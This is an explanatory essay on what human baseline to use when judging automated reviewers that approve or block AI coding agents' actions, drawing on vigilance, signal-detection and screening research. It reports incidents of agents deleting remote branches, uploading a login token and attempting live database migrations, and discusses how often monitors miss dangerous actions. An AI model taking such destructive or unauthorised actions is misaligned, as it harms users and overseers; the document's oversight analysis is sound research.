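# Ideal or Actual Reviewers: Choosing a Human Baseline for AI Agents When Review Quality Falls with Volume

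## What is being compared: agents, reviewers and four baselines

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools to act on a computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages, step by step, until it finishes the task or is stopped. Often a person has reviewed its actions by clicking "approve" or "refuse". In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, described an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in the person's place. This reviewer let through 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against".

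Anthropic then named two baselines for the automated reviewer. The reviewer was a substantial improvement for a user who had switched off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for a user who approved every action carefully. Neither baseline was the user the post begins with, who has clicked "approve" so many times that they no longer pay attention. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used that user as the baseline, reporting tests of whether the automated reviewer was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Which of these users is the right baseline depends on the decision someone is trying to make, not on the technology.

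### Where a person can check the work

A user gives the agent an instruction in plain English, such as to clean up old branches (parallel copies of the code that developers work on separately before merging them). The model picks a step, the program around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks another. Most steps are routine, but Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a live database.

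Whether an action is dangerous depends partly on what the user wanted. Deleting a remote branch is routine if the user asked for it and destructive if the user meant only the local copies, so nobody can label the action reliably from the command alone. This complicates every measurement of a reviewer, human or automated, because somebody has to decide beforehand which actions were dangerous.

A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve or refuse one action before it runs. When the automated reviewer launched, Claude Code prompted by default before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explained. That setting is still available as "Manual mode", but most sessions no longer start in it.

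A person can also step in earlier, by reviewing the agent's plan. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a plan mode in which the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and ordinarily cannot edit the source until the user approves. There are fewer plans than permission prompts, and each plan contains more to disagree with. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The gap is consistent with people reading plans and skimming prompts, but does not prove that they do, since users may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

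Or the person can wait for the finished work, usually a pull request, which is a set of code changes that a developer or an agent submits for review before it joins the main code. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight under the automated reviewer, and its engineers find pull requests waiting in the morning. Models also review at this stage. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model that could access and run the whole codebase caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines and a little context.

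Review after the fact works for some harms but not others. A reviewer can reject a bad edit, which is the reason Anthropic gives for allowing edits inside the project folder without checking them at the time. But a pull request shows only changes to code, so the reviewer would not see that a token had been sent to the wrong cluster, and rejecting the pull request would not undo that.

With prompts, plans and pull requests, a person reviews one piece of work at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over many tasks and retrain or redesign it, and from "compliance" oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. A company that stops prompting its engineers may therefore still have people overseeing the agent, but they will find out about a bad action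 after it has happened and can only prevent later ones.

### Two comparisons that people run together

Someone who argues for fewer permission prompts may be making either of two claims, which need separate evidence: that an automated reviewer does the job better than a person, or that the agent can do without a reviewer.

Comparing reviewers means holding the agent and its proposed actions fixed and changing only who reviews them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, fits this description fairly closely. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and it must request approval to do anything outside. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the automated version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and the approval policy stay the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human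 oversight*, illustrate the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Some 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user; the automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7, and after 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue. A comparison of reviewers concerns only those 720 actions, because neither a person nor a model would have reviewed the rest.

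In Claude Code's version, the automated reviewer is a less exact replacement for the human one, because the two see different actions. As Anthropic described it in March, edits inside the project folder run without review, whereas Manual mode would ask the user about each one. The program also sets aside any broad standing permissions the user has granted, such as a rule that allows all shell commands, so the automated reviewer sees commands that the user had told the program never to ask about. A test that gives both reviewers identical commands does not measure the effect of either change.

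The other comparison is between an agent that runs unreviewed and the same agent under human review. The relevant measure is harm, which depends on how often the agent proposes dangerous actions. Suppose it proposes 10 in every 1,000 actions, and a human reviewer catches 2 of them while an automated reviewer would catch 8. Replacing the person with the automated reviewer then prevents six more dangerous actions, and removing the person without a replacement lets through only two more. Both results make automation look good because the person catches so few dangerous actions. Neither result establishes whether an agent that attempts 10 dangerous actions in 1,000 should be running at all.

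Now suppose a better agent proposes one dangerous action in 100,000. Removing the reviewer then adds almost no risk, while the automated reviewer may still outperform the person by just as much. So a weak human reviewer is a good reason to look for a stronger one, but it doesn't show whether the agent is safe without a reviewer.

### Four baselines

The *ideal-reviewer baseline* is the performance of a competent person who examines every item with full attention and enough time. It measures how much human judgement could contribute, and so how much a deployer might be giving up. Anthropic was using this baseline when it called its automated reviewer a possible regression. In its August post, Anthropic is confident in the new default but still recommends that users review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

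The *actual-reviewer baseline* is the performance of the people who do the reviewing now, at their real workload and with dangerous items as rare as they are in practice. Comparing a proposed change with this baseline shows whether it would make things better or worse than they are today. The result depends on which reviewers are measured. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on which humans the researchers sampled, often whoever was easy to get. A company's own engineers, working in code they will have to maintain, may review quite differently from the paid testers in Anthropic's August experiment. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so the actual baseline for those sessions is no review.

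The *no-review baseline* is the same agent with nobody, human or automated, approving its actions. It is used to measure what a reviewer adds. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and that reduction has to be measured from a starting point. They also warn that human overseers can introduce errors of their own, so a reviewer's contribution could in principle be negative. Without review, the agent's training still provides some protection, and a sandbox may too.

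The *best-practicable baseline* is the performance of human review redesigned as well as cost allows, with fewer items, better displays and breaks. Comparing agents with it tests whether replacing people is the right remedy for poor review, or whether repairing the review would do as well. It is the easiest of the four baselines to leave out, because somebody has to build the better process before anyone can measure it. Anthropic's August tests used permission prompts as they stood. Yet some of the repairs are easy and well known. OpenAI advises users whose automated reviewer receives too many mundane requests to fix the sandbox boundary first, with narrow rules for commands they know to be safe. This advice seems to apply even more to human reviewers, because they get tired.

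British regulators have faced a similar choice over self-driving cars. The government consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three standards that the Law Commissions of England and Scotland put forward: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The average is the lower standard because it includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. The government proposes "careful and competent". Some respondents thought even that was too low for machines that never tire, while others feared that a higher standard would delay cars that could already prevent injuries. The governing statute uses two baselines, aiming for cars that match careful and competent drivers and for roads that are safer than they would otherwise be.

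An ideal human baseline can be specific. Waymo tests its driving system in collision scenarios against a model driver whose reaction times are statistically fitted to those of real people who had their eyes on the road when the conflict arose. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company can make this driver quicker or slower by changing one parameter, much as if it had chosen a different percentile of the population. Someone therefore has to choose how ideal the baseline should be. The parallel with agents is imperfect because plenty of people drive carefully and competently for most of a journey, whereas it is much less clear that anyone reads the hundredth permission prompt of the day the way they read the first.

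### Measuring a reviewer

Whichever human a deployer picks, the comparison needs numbers. Suppose two reviewers each examine the same 1,000 items, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Items | Reviewer A stops | Reviewer B stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless | 990 | 99 | 396 |
| All | 1,000 | 107 | 404 |

The *prevalence*, the share of items that are dangerous, is 1%. The *catch rate*, the share of dangerous items that a reviewer stops, is 80% for both A and B. The *miss rate*, the share of dangerous items that a reviewer lets through, is therefore 20%. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless items that a reviewer stops, is 10% for A and 40% for B. Anthropic reports the miss rate as a "false-negative rate", and OpenAI reports the catch rate as "recall".

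On catch rate alone A and B are equals, yet B gets there by stopping four items in ten. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that the catch rate mixes together. Imagine that every item gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous items make a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer stops whatever exceeds a private cut-off. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two ranges lie. *Response bias* is where the reviewer puts the cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

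d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion to standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell dangerous items from harmless ones. The value of c is positive when a reviewer is reluctant to stop items and negative when a reviewer is ready to stop them. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses this.) Reviewer A has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Reviewer B has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and a c of −0.29. B is about half as sensitive as A and matches A's catch rate only because B is more willing to stop items.

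Two reviewers can also have equal sensitivity and get different results. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test but have the same d′ of 2.0, because one is readier to say "yes". For a reviewer of agents, the more worrying shift is towards approval. If A became impatient with false alarms and stopped only 1% of harmless items, the catch rate would fall from 80% to about 42% with no loss of sensitivity. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend this framework for studying people who oversee AI, partly because different conditions may affect sensitivity and bias. For example, a clearer display might help a reviewer who cannot see the danger but do little for one who sees it and approves the item anyway.

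Accuracy and approval rates can mislead when dangerous items are rare. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 items without looking is right 99% of the time but catches nothing, while A, who catches eight dangerous items, is right about 90% of the time. Anthropic takes users' 97% approval rate on permission prompts as a sign that many click reflexively. They may well do so, but at a prevalence of 1% a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Telling attentive users from inattentive ones requires knowing which items were dangerous and whether users approved them.

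The formulas assume that both ranges of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no decisions cannot test this assumption; the reviewer would have to give graded ratings. The formulas also fail at the extremes. If a reviewer catches all ten dangerous items, z is infinite, and the usual fix is to count half an item as missed, which makes the catch rate 95%. With only ten such items, one more miss changes the catch rate by ten points. Real dangerous actions are hard to collect in quantity. Anthropic had 52, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice.

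## How detection falls with time on a monitoring task

The ideal-reviewer baseline assumes a person who gives every item full attention. Sustaining that attention became a military problem in the Second World War, when British radar observers flew over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to care, but they missed more and more of the blips on their screens the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, recounts that the Royal Air Force took the problem to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. Psychologists call this decline in detection during a monitoring task the *vigilance decrement*. They can produce it reliably in the laboratory, but it has proved surprisingly hard to find among people doing their ordinary jobs.

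### Mackworth's clock

In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a dial. A participant watched a six-inch pointer move the same distance every second round a plain white surface and reported each time it skipped a step. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. A participant who missed a skip could not go back and look again.

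Some participants watched for two hours without a break. They were most accurate in the first half hour. Their accuracy then dropped by about 10%, and it declined much more slowly for the rest of the watch.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the drop. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half hour recovered completely. Others watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Waiting for the message made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply once it came. Warning people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) credits the interruption for the improvement after the phone call and concludes that urging people to be attentive had no effect. This suggests that reminding reviewers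 to be careful may not improve their reviews.

Teichner's *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972) pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals. Detection of stationary signals fell quickly but only slightly, with essentially all of the loss occurring in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He criticized the evidence harshly. Few experimenters had established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, most gave them little practice, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period of fastest change.

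Detection does not decline in every monitoring task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor at once, detection fell little or not at all over several hours. But the participants missed many signals throughout, so a reviewer's catch rate may be steady and still be low.

### Lost sensitivity, reluctance or lapses

In the earlier example, reviewer A caught 80% of the dangerous items and stopped 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose that after an hour A catches only 60% of the dangerous items. A may have lost sensitivity, or A's response bias may have shifted towards reluctance to stop anything. A may also be as good as before when looking, but now approve a quarter of the items without looking at them, which researchers call *lapses*.

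| What changed | Dangerous items stopped, of 10 | Harmless items stopped, of 990 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 99 | 10% |
| Lower sensitivity | 6 | 242 | 24% |
| More reluctance | 6 | 30 | 3% |
| Lapses on a quarter of items | 6 | 74 | 7.5% |

The second row holds c at 0.22, and the third holds d′ at 2.12. The catch rate is the same in all three cases, but the false-alarm rate ranges from 3% to 24%.

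The remedies differ too. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs a rest, a clearer display or a replacement, and telling them to be stricter would only add to the 242 false alarms. A reluctant reviewer needs a reason to stop more items, such as being told what they have missed. A reviewer whose attention lapses needs interruptions or fewer items, and a clearer display will do little because they aren't looking at it during a lapse.

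The standard formulas don't distinguish lapses from the other two. For the figures in the last row, they give a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.59, as though A had lost some sensitivity and become more reluctant.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of these changes explains the decrement. That year Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s Parasuraman had reconciled most of the results with the rule that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

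See and colleagues (1995) found that the loss was much more widespread. Their meta-analysis, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the variation in the data. The average was 0.71, and the vast majority of conditions showed some decline. Sensitivity also fell on slow tasks, with an average of 0.91 across seven slow conditions that didn't require people to compare the signal with a remembered standard. The effect of speed depended on the task. When people had to compare a sensory signal, such as a brightness, with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

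Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) replied that many such losses in sensitivity could be artefacts of easy tasks. People watching for rare, obvious signals raise almost no false alarms. If they then become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall further. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) describes this floor effect as a major limitation of current vigilance research. For example, a reviewer might stop none of 990 harmless items either early or late in a session, while the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. With the usual half-item correction, d′ would drop from 4.13 to 3.54, even if the reviewer had only become more reluctant to stop items.

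Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named common objects. For another, some of the other words were lures, which named creatures without four legs. Lures appeared as often as targets and tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups when measured over all the words. When the researchers compared only targets with lures, sensitivity no longer declined, but people still grew more reluctant to respond.

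Their critics complained that they had ignored large parts of the literature. Jerison, another vigilance researcher, had already objected in the 1970s that deliberately inducing false alarms might remove whatever makes a task a test of sustained attention. This worry seems fair, but it doesn't make the earlier measurements valid, because if the natural task produces too few false alarms to estimate sensitivity, it can't show that sensitivity has fallen.

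McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated lapses, reluctance to report a signal and lost sensitivity by varying signal strength and plotting detection against it. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a lapsing observer misses even the strongest signals. Reluctance moves the curve sideways, and lost sensitivity makes it less steep. They found strong evidence of all three changes between the early and late parts of the watch. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set, they found evidence of lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but that rejecting such losses altogether is unwarranted. Growing reluctance is the most consistent finding across the seventy-five years they review.

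### Running out, drifting off or economising

One leading explanation, *resource theory*, is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can replenish it. This fits the finding that detection often declines more steeply when items come faster, as well as the distress that people commonly report after a monitoring session.

*Underload theory* instead attributes the decline to boredom. Monotonous work gives people too little to think about, so their attention wanders and they miss signals. If this is right, detection should fall most among people with the fewest items to inspect.

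According to a third family of theories, people could keep up the effort but come to see it as not worthwhile. Rubinstein (2020) proposed a version for visual inspection, in which searchers save their resources by working faster and more readily saying that there is nothing to find. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reports a similar interpretation of the laboratory results, in which motivation and effort explain much of the shift in bias.

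Some of the reluctance may come from how participants practised rather than from tiredness. Experimenters have often let people practise with far more signals than the real watch contains, as Teichner complained. Participants who expect frequent signals and then meet few have good reason to become more cautious about reporting them. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation, which implies that part of the decrement is people learning how rare signals are.

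Feedback can help test these theories because it tells participants about their past answers without giving them rest. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) gave some participants periodic feedback during an 18-minute task. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations between the first and last blocks without feedback, but by only 0.40 with it. Participants who had feedback also kept up their hits and became less reluctant than the others to report a signal. It is hard to explain such a large benefit with a pure depletion theory, but easy with an effort theory. Some decline remained, however, and the floor problem could affect the sensitivity figures if false alarms were rare. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will fully explain the decline, because several of these processes can operate at once.

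### Airport screeners

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers who knew that nothing depended on their answers. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical index, but only four that had looked for it in real work. European rules already limit airport security officers to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images of baggage before a break or a change of task.

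Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, got permission to relax that limit at one international airport. They randomly assigned 41 screeners to two groups for 18 weeks. In one group, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour, stopping earlier if they felt tired, while the other 19 kept to about 20 minutes. Software inserted pictures of prohibited items into the images of real bags, so the researchers could calculate a catch rate from known threats. Together, the two groups inspected 436,512 images.

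Screeners caught 85.5% of the inserted threats in the longer sessions and 85.7% in the shorter ones. Within the longer sessions, the catch rate held steady at low and average workloads and declined with time only when images came quickly. As sessions went on, screeners also decided faster and sent slightly fewer bags for hand searches.

This pattern is evidence against underload theory, because the screeners with few bags to look at should have been the ones who declined. Resource theory explains the effect of workload better, but it doesn't explain why depleted people would speed up. Buser and colleagues favour Rubinstein's theory that the screeners were economising. The researchers could not tell whether sensitivity or bias had changed, because they knew how many bags the screeners had rejected but not how many of those bags were harmless.

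According to Buser and colleagues, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) had earlier found the same effect of workload in another set of airport records. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the miss rate roughly doubled. The catch rate was stable at slower rates. In an hour-long simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decrease in performance, with or without a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes.

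The four-month study was small, and its screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. They could also stop when they were tired, so the results may not carry over to an airport that makes everyone screen for a full hour. But differences between screeners accounted for about 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. A baseline measured on actual reviewers at that airport would therefore depend more on which screeners were sampled than on how far into a session they were tested.

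### Breast screening

In England, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of roughly 40 women. If attention fades during a batch, two readers who work in the same order will both be least attentive for the same women. Having one of them read the batch in reverse order should then catch more cancers.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers detect more cancers when they read a batch of mammograms in opposite orders. The randomized trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software assigned each batch at random to the same order or opposite orders. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. They called back 4.14% and 4.17% for further tests, and disagreed about 3.43% and 3.48%, respectively.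 None of these differences was statistically significant.

The null result is informative because the trial was designed to be large enough to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also looked at how individual readers performed through a batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost identical for the first and fortieth woman, but the share of women a reader wanted to call back fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

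A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the readers might have stopped before they tired. In the 2024 follow-up, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore joined batches that a reader had examined without a 20-minute pause, giving sequences of up to 200 women. They also counted misses by including cancers found within three years of a clear result. They still found no decline in the share of cancers detected. Between the start of a sequence and the 200th woman, the call-back rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

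Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this as an improvement in accuracy, and it is one for the women spared needless tests. In signal-detection terms, though, it looks like the shift towards reluctance familiar from laboratory studies, with no clear change in sensitivity. The shift did little harm because the readers started out so willing to call women back. Only about one in five of the women recalled in the 2016 trial had cancer. Raising the cut-off a little mostly excluded women whose images showed minimal signs.

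In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and detected cancers fell by 5%. The study did not count missed cancers, and it controlled less well for differences between early and late cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian readers may have been working at a point where becoming more reluctant to flag cases meant missing more cancers.

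The English follow-up also has a weakness, because readers chose when to stop. The researchers found the same patterns when they compared only sessions of similar length, so the patterns don't simply reflect a difference between readers who like long sessions and readers who like short ones. But a reader may have carried on to the two-hundredth case only on days when she felt alert. The evidence therefore supports letting experts judge their own limits, but is much less informative about what would happen if someone else set the pace.

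### How agent review compares

The closest match to Mackworth's participant is a user who has switched off permission prompts and watches the agent's commands scroll past. Dangerous commands are rare, each is on the screen briefly, and the agent goes ahead unless the user intervenes. A user whose attention lapses for a few seconds can miss a dangerous command.

A permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it, so the user can study it for as long as they like. Mammogram readers can do the same, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this control over the pace is one reason they found no decrement. Prompts also usually arrive much more slowly than the items in Parasuraman's high-speed tasks, which came every 2.5 seconds or less. If the user does something else between prompts, they aren't monitoring continuously. We therefore can't assume that laboratory curves for two hours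 of continuous monitoring apply to a user who answers 50 prompts over a working day.

But control over the pace helps less when taking time delays the user's own work. The agent is idle until the user answers, so it is tempting to save effort on the review. Someone supervising several agents may also face a queue of prompts they did not choose, which is more like the busy periods at the airport, when catch rates did fall.

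The judgement itself can also be harder to sustain, because the user often has to compare a command with an instruction remembered from perhaps an hour ago. In the laboratory, tasks that required comparison with a remembered standard produced some of the steepest declines in detection, although those standards were mostly simple sights and sounds.

Airport screeners also got immediate feedback, because the software told them when an image had contained an inserted threat. A user who approves a dangerous command may learn of it much later or never, and so misses the correction that reduced the decrement in the 2026 experiments.

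English mammogram readers are also specialists who must examine at least 5,000 women's images a year and compare their results with those of their peers. Users of coding agents have no equivalent qualification. They may also have fewer false alarms to eliminate than the readers do, because they already approve the great majority of permission prompts. If many of the commands they refuse are harmless, they could refuse less often without approving many more dangerous ones. But if most are dangerous, even a small shift towards approval would be harmful.

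## How rarity, repetition and trust lower detection

Rest helps a reviewer whose attention has declined over a session, but it helps much less when a reviewer misses dangerous items because they are rare, because the prompts all look alike, or because the agent is nearly always right. Any of these can affect a reviewer who has just started.

### Rarity

In a visual search experiment, people report whether a target is present among other objects. They can usually look for as long as they like, so a moment of inattention won't make them miss the target, as it could on Mackworth's clock. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people still miss rare targets. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.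 Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, traced the tendency to miss rare targets to two thresholds. One is how much evidence a searcher needs before calling an object a target, and the other is how long they search before concluding that there isn't one. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence and gave up sooner, but their sensitivity did not change.

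Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report a target at low prevalence than at about 50% prevalence. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. The true shift in reluctance may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

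Some reluctance is sensible when targets are rare. According to signal detection theory, a reviewer should stop an item only if the impression it makes is more likely to come from a dangerous item than from a harmless one, by a factor of at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence. With equal costs, the factor is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. Reviewer A, who has a d′ of 2.12, would then make the fewest errors by catching only 13% of the dangerous items. A's actual catch rate of 80% is the right choice if a miss costs about 62 times as much as a false alarm. So reluctance becomes a mistake when misses are very expensive and the reviewer behaves as though they weren't.

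Professional training does not remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). The most realistic test took place in the breast-screening service of an American hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which kept prevalence at about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

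The two settings also differed in stakes, since the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful there. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant. These rates imply a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which is the expected shift in bias. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 against 1.79, so something besides reluctance may have contributed. Both measures are rough, because the rates were pooled over readers with different cut-offs.

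Overall prevalence may understate the problem, because people also seem to adjust to how rare each kind of target is. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A user who has learned to watch for deleted files may therefore still miss an uploaded login token.

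Laboratory figures could exaggerate the effect of rarity on people who approve agents' actions, because many experiments told participants after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in bias was about one standard deviation larger with such feedback than without it. In Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people judged images of skin lesions. Low prevalence made them more reluctant to report a target when they received feedback, but had no significant effect when they didn't. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found much the same among both medical professionals and novices looking for cancerous blood cells.

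Users of agents are rarely told whether each approval was correct. But a command that runs without visible harm looks like confirmation that approving it was correct, so users may be closer to the feedback condition than they seem. The feedback that reduced the vigilance decrement was periodic, so its effect may have differed from that of feedback on every decision.

Wandering attention may explain more of the misses when there is no feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more of the rare targets, but a model that predicted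 accuracy from mind wandering alone did about as well as models that also included prevalence. The researchers conclude that mind wandering accounts for most of the effect. They could not randomly assign mind wandering as they did prevalence, so the causal claim is less secure than the correlation. If they are right, persuading reviewers to be less reluctant will not help much, because many of the misses are lapses of attention.

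Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because people who see the same mix of items tend to make the same mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when these made up 10% of the images. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate. Letting any one reviewer stop an item would lower the miss rate but cause more false alarms.

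Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection of rare targets. It placed bursts of common targets with feedback among long stretches of rare targets without feedback, and it also raised false alarms. Epping and colleagues applied the same principle on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled, and the platform mixed in test images that gave feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images showed them than when 20% did. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

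### Repetition

Warnings can lose their effect even when many of them are serious. *Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018) measured it in the brain over five days and in behaviour over three weeks.

In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner at a fixed time each day while a camera tracked their eyes. Every day they saw 20 computer security warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 whose appearance changed each time, with a symbol, a red background or an animation. The researchers mixed in new images of ordinary software as a baseline, to separate habituation to the warnings from general fatigue.

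Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on them. The changing warnings lost less attention. Some attention returned overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. An earlier brain-imaging study, which Schneier quotes in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, found a dramatic drop in visual processing at only the second exposure.

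To see whether people's behaviour changed too, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told participants that it was independent of the researchers. For 15 weekdays, 102 students chose and installed three apps a day on their own phones, seeing about five permission warnings a day. They had instructions not to install any app that requested one of four listed dangerous permissions, such as deleting photos. At first, participants rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always had the same layout rejected 55%, and those whose warnings changed appearance rejected 76%.

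Rarity can't explain this drop, because more than a third of the warnings listed a dangerous permission. Long sessions can't explain it either, because participants saw five warnings a day. Participants may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, but this was equally true in both groups, so it doesn't explain why changing the layout helped. Three weeks is too short to show whether that benefit lasts.

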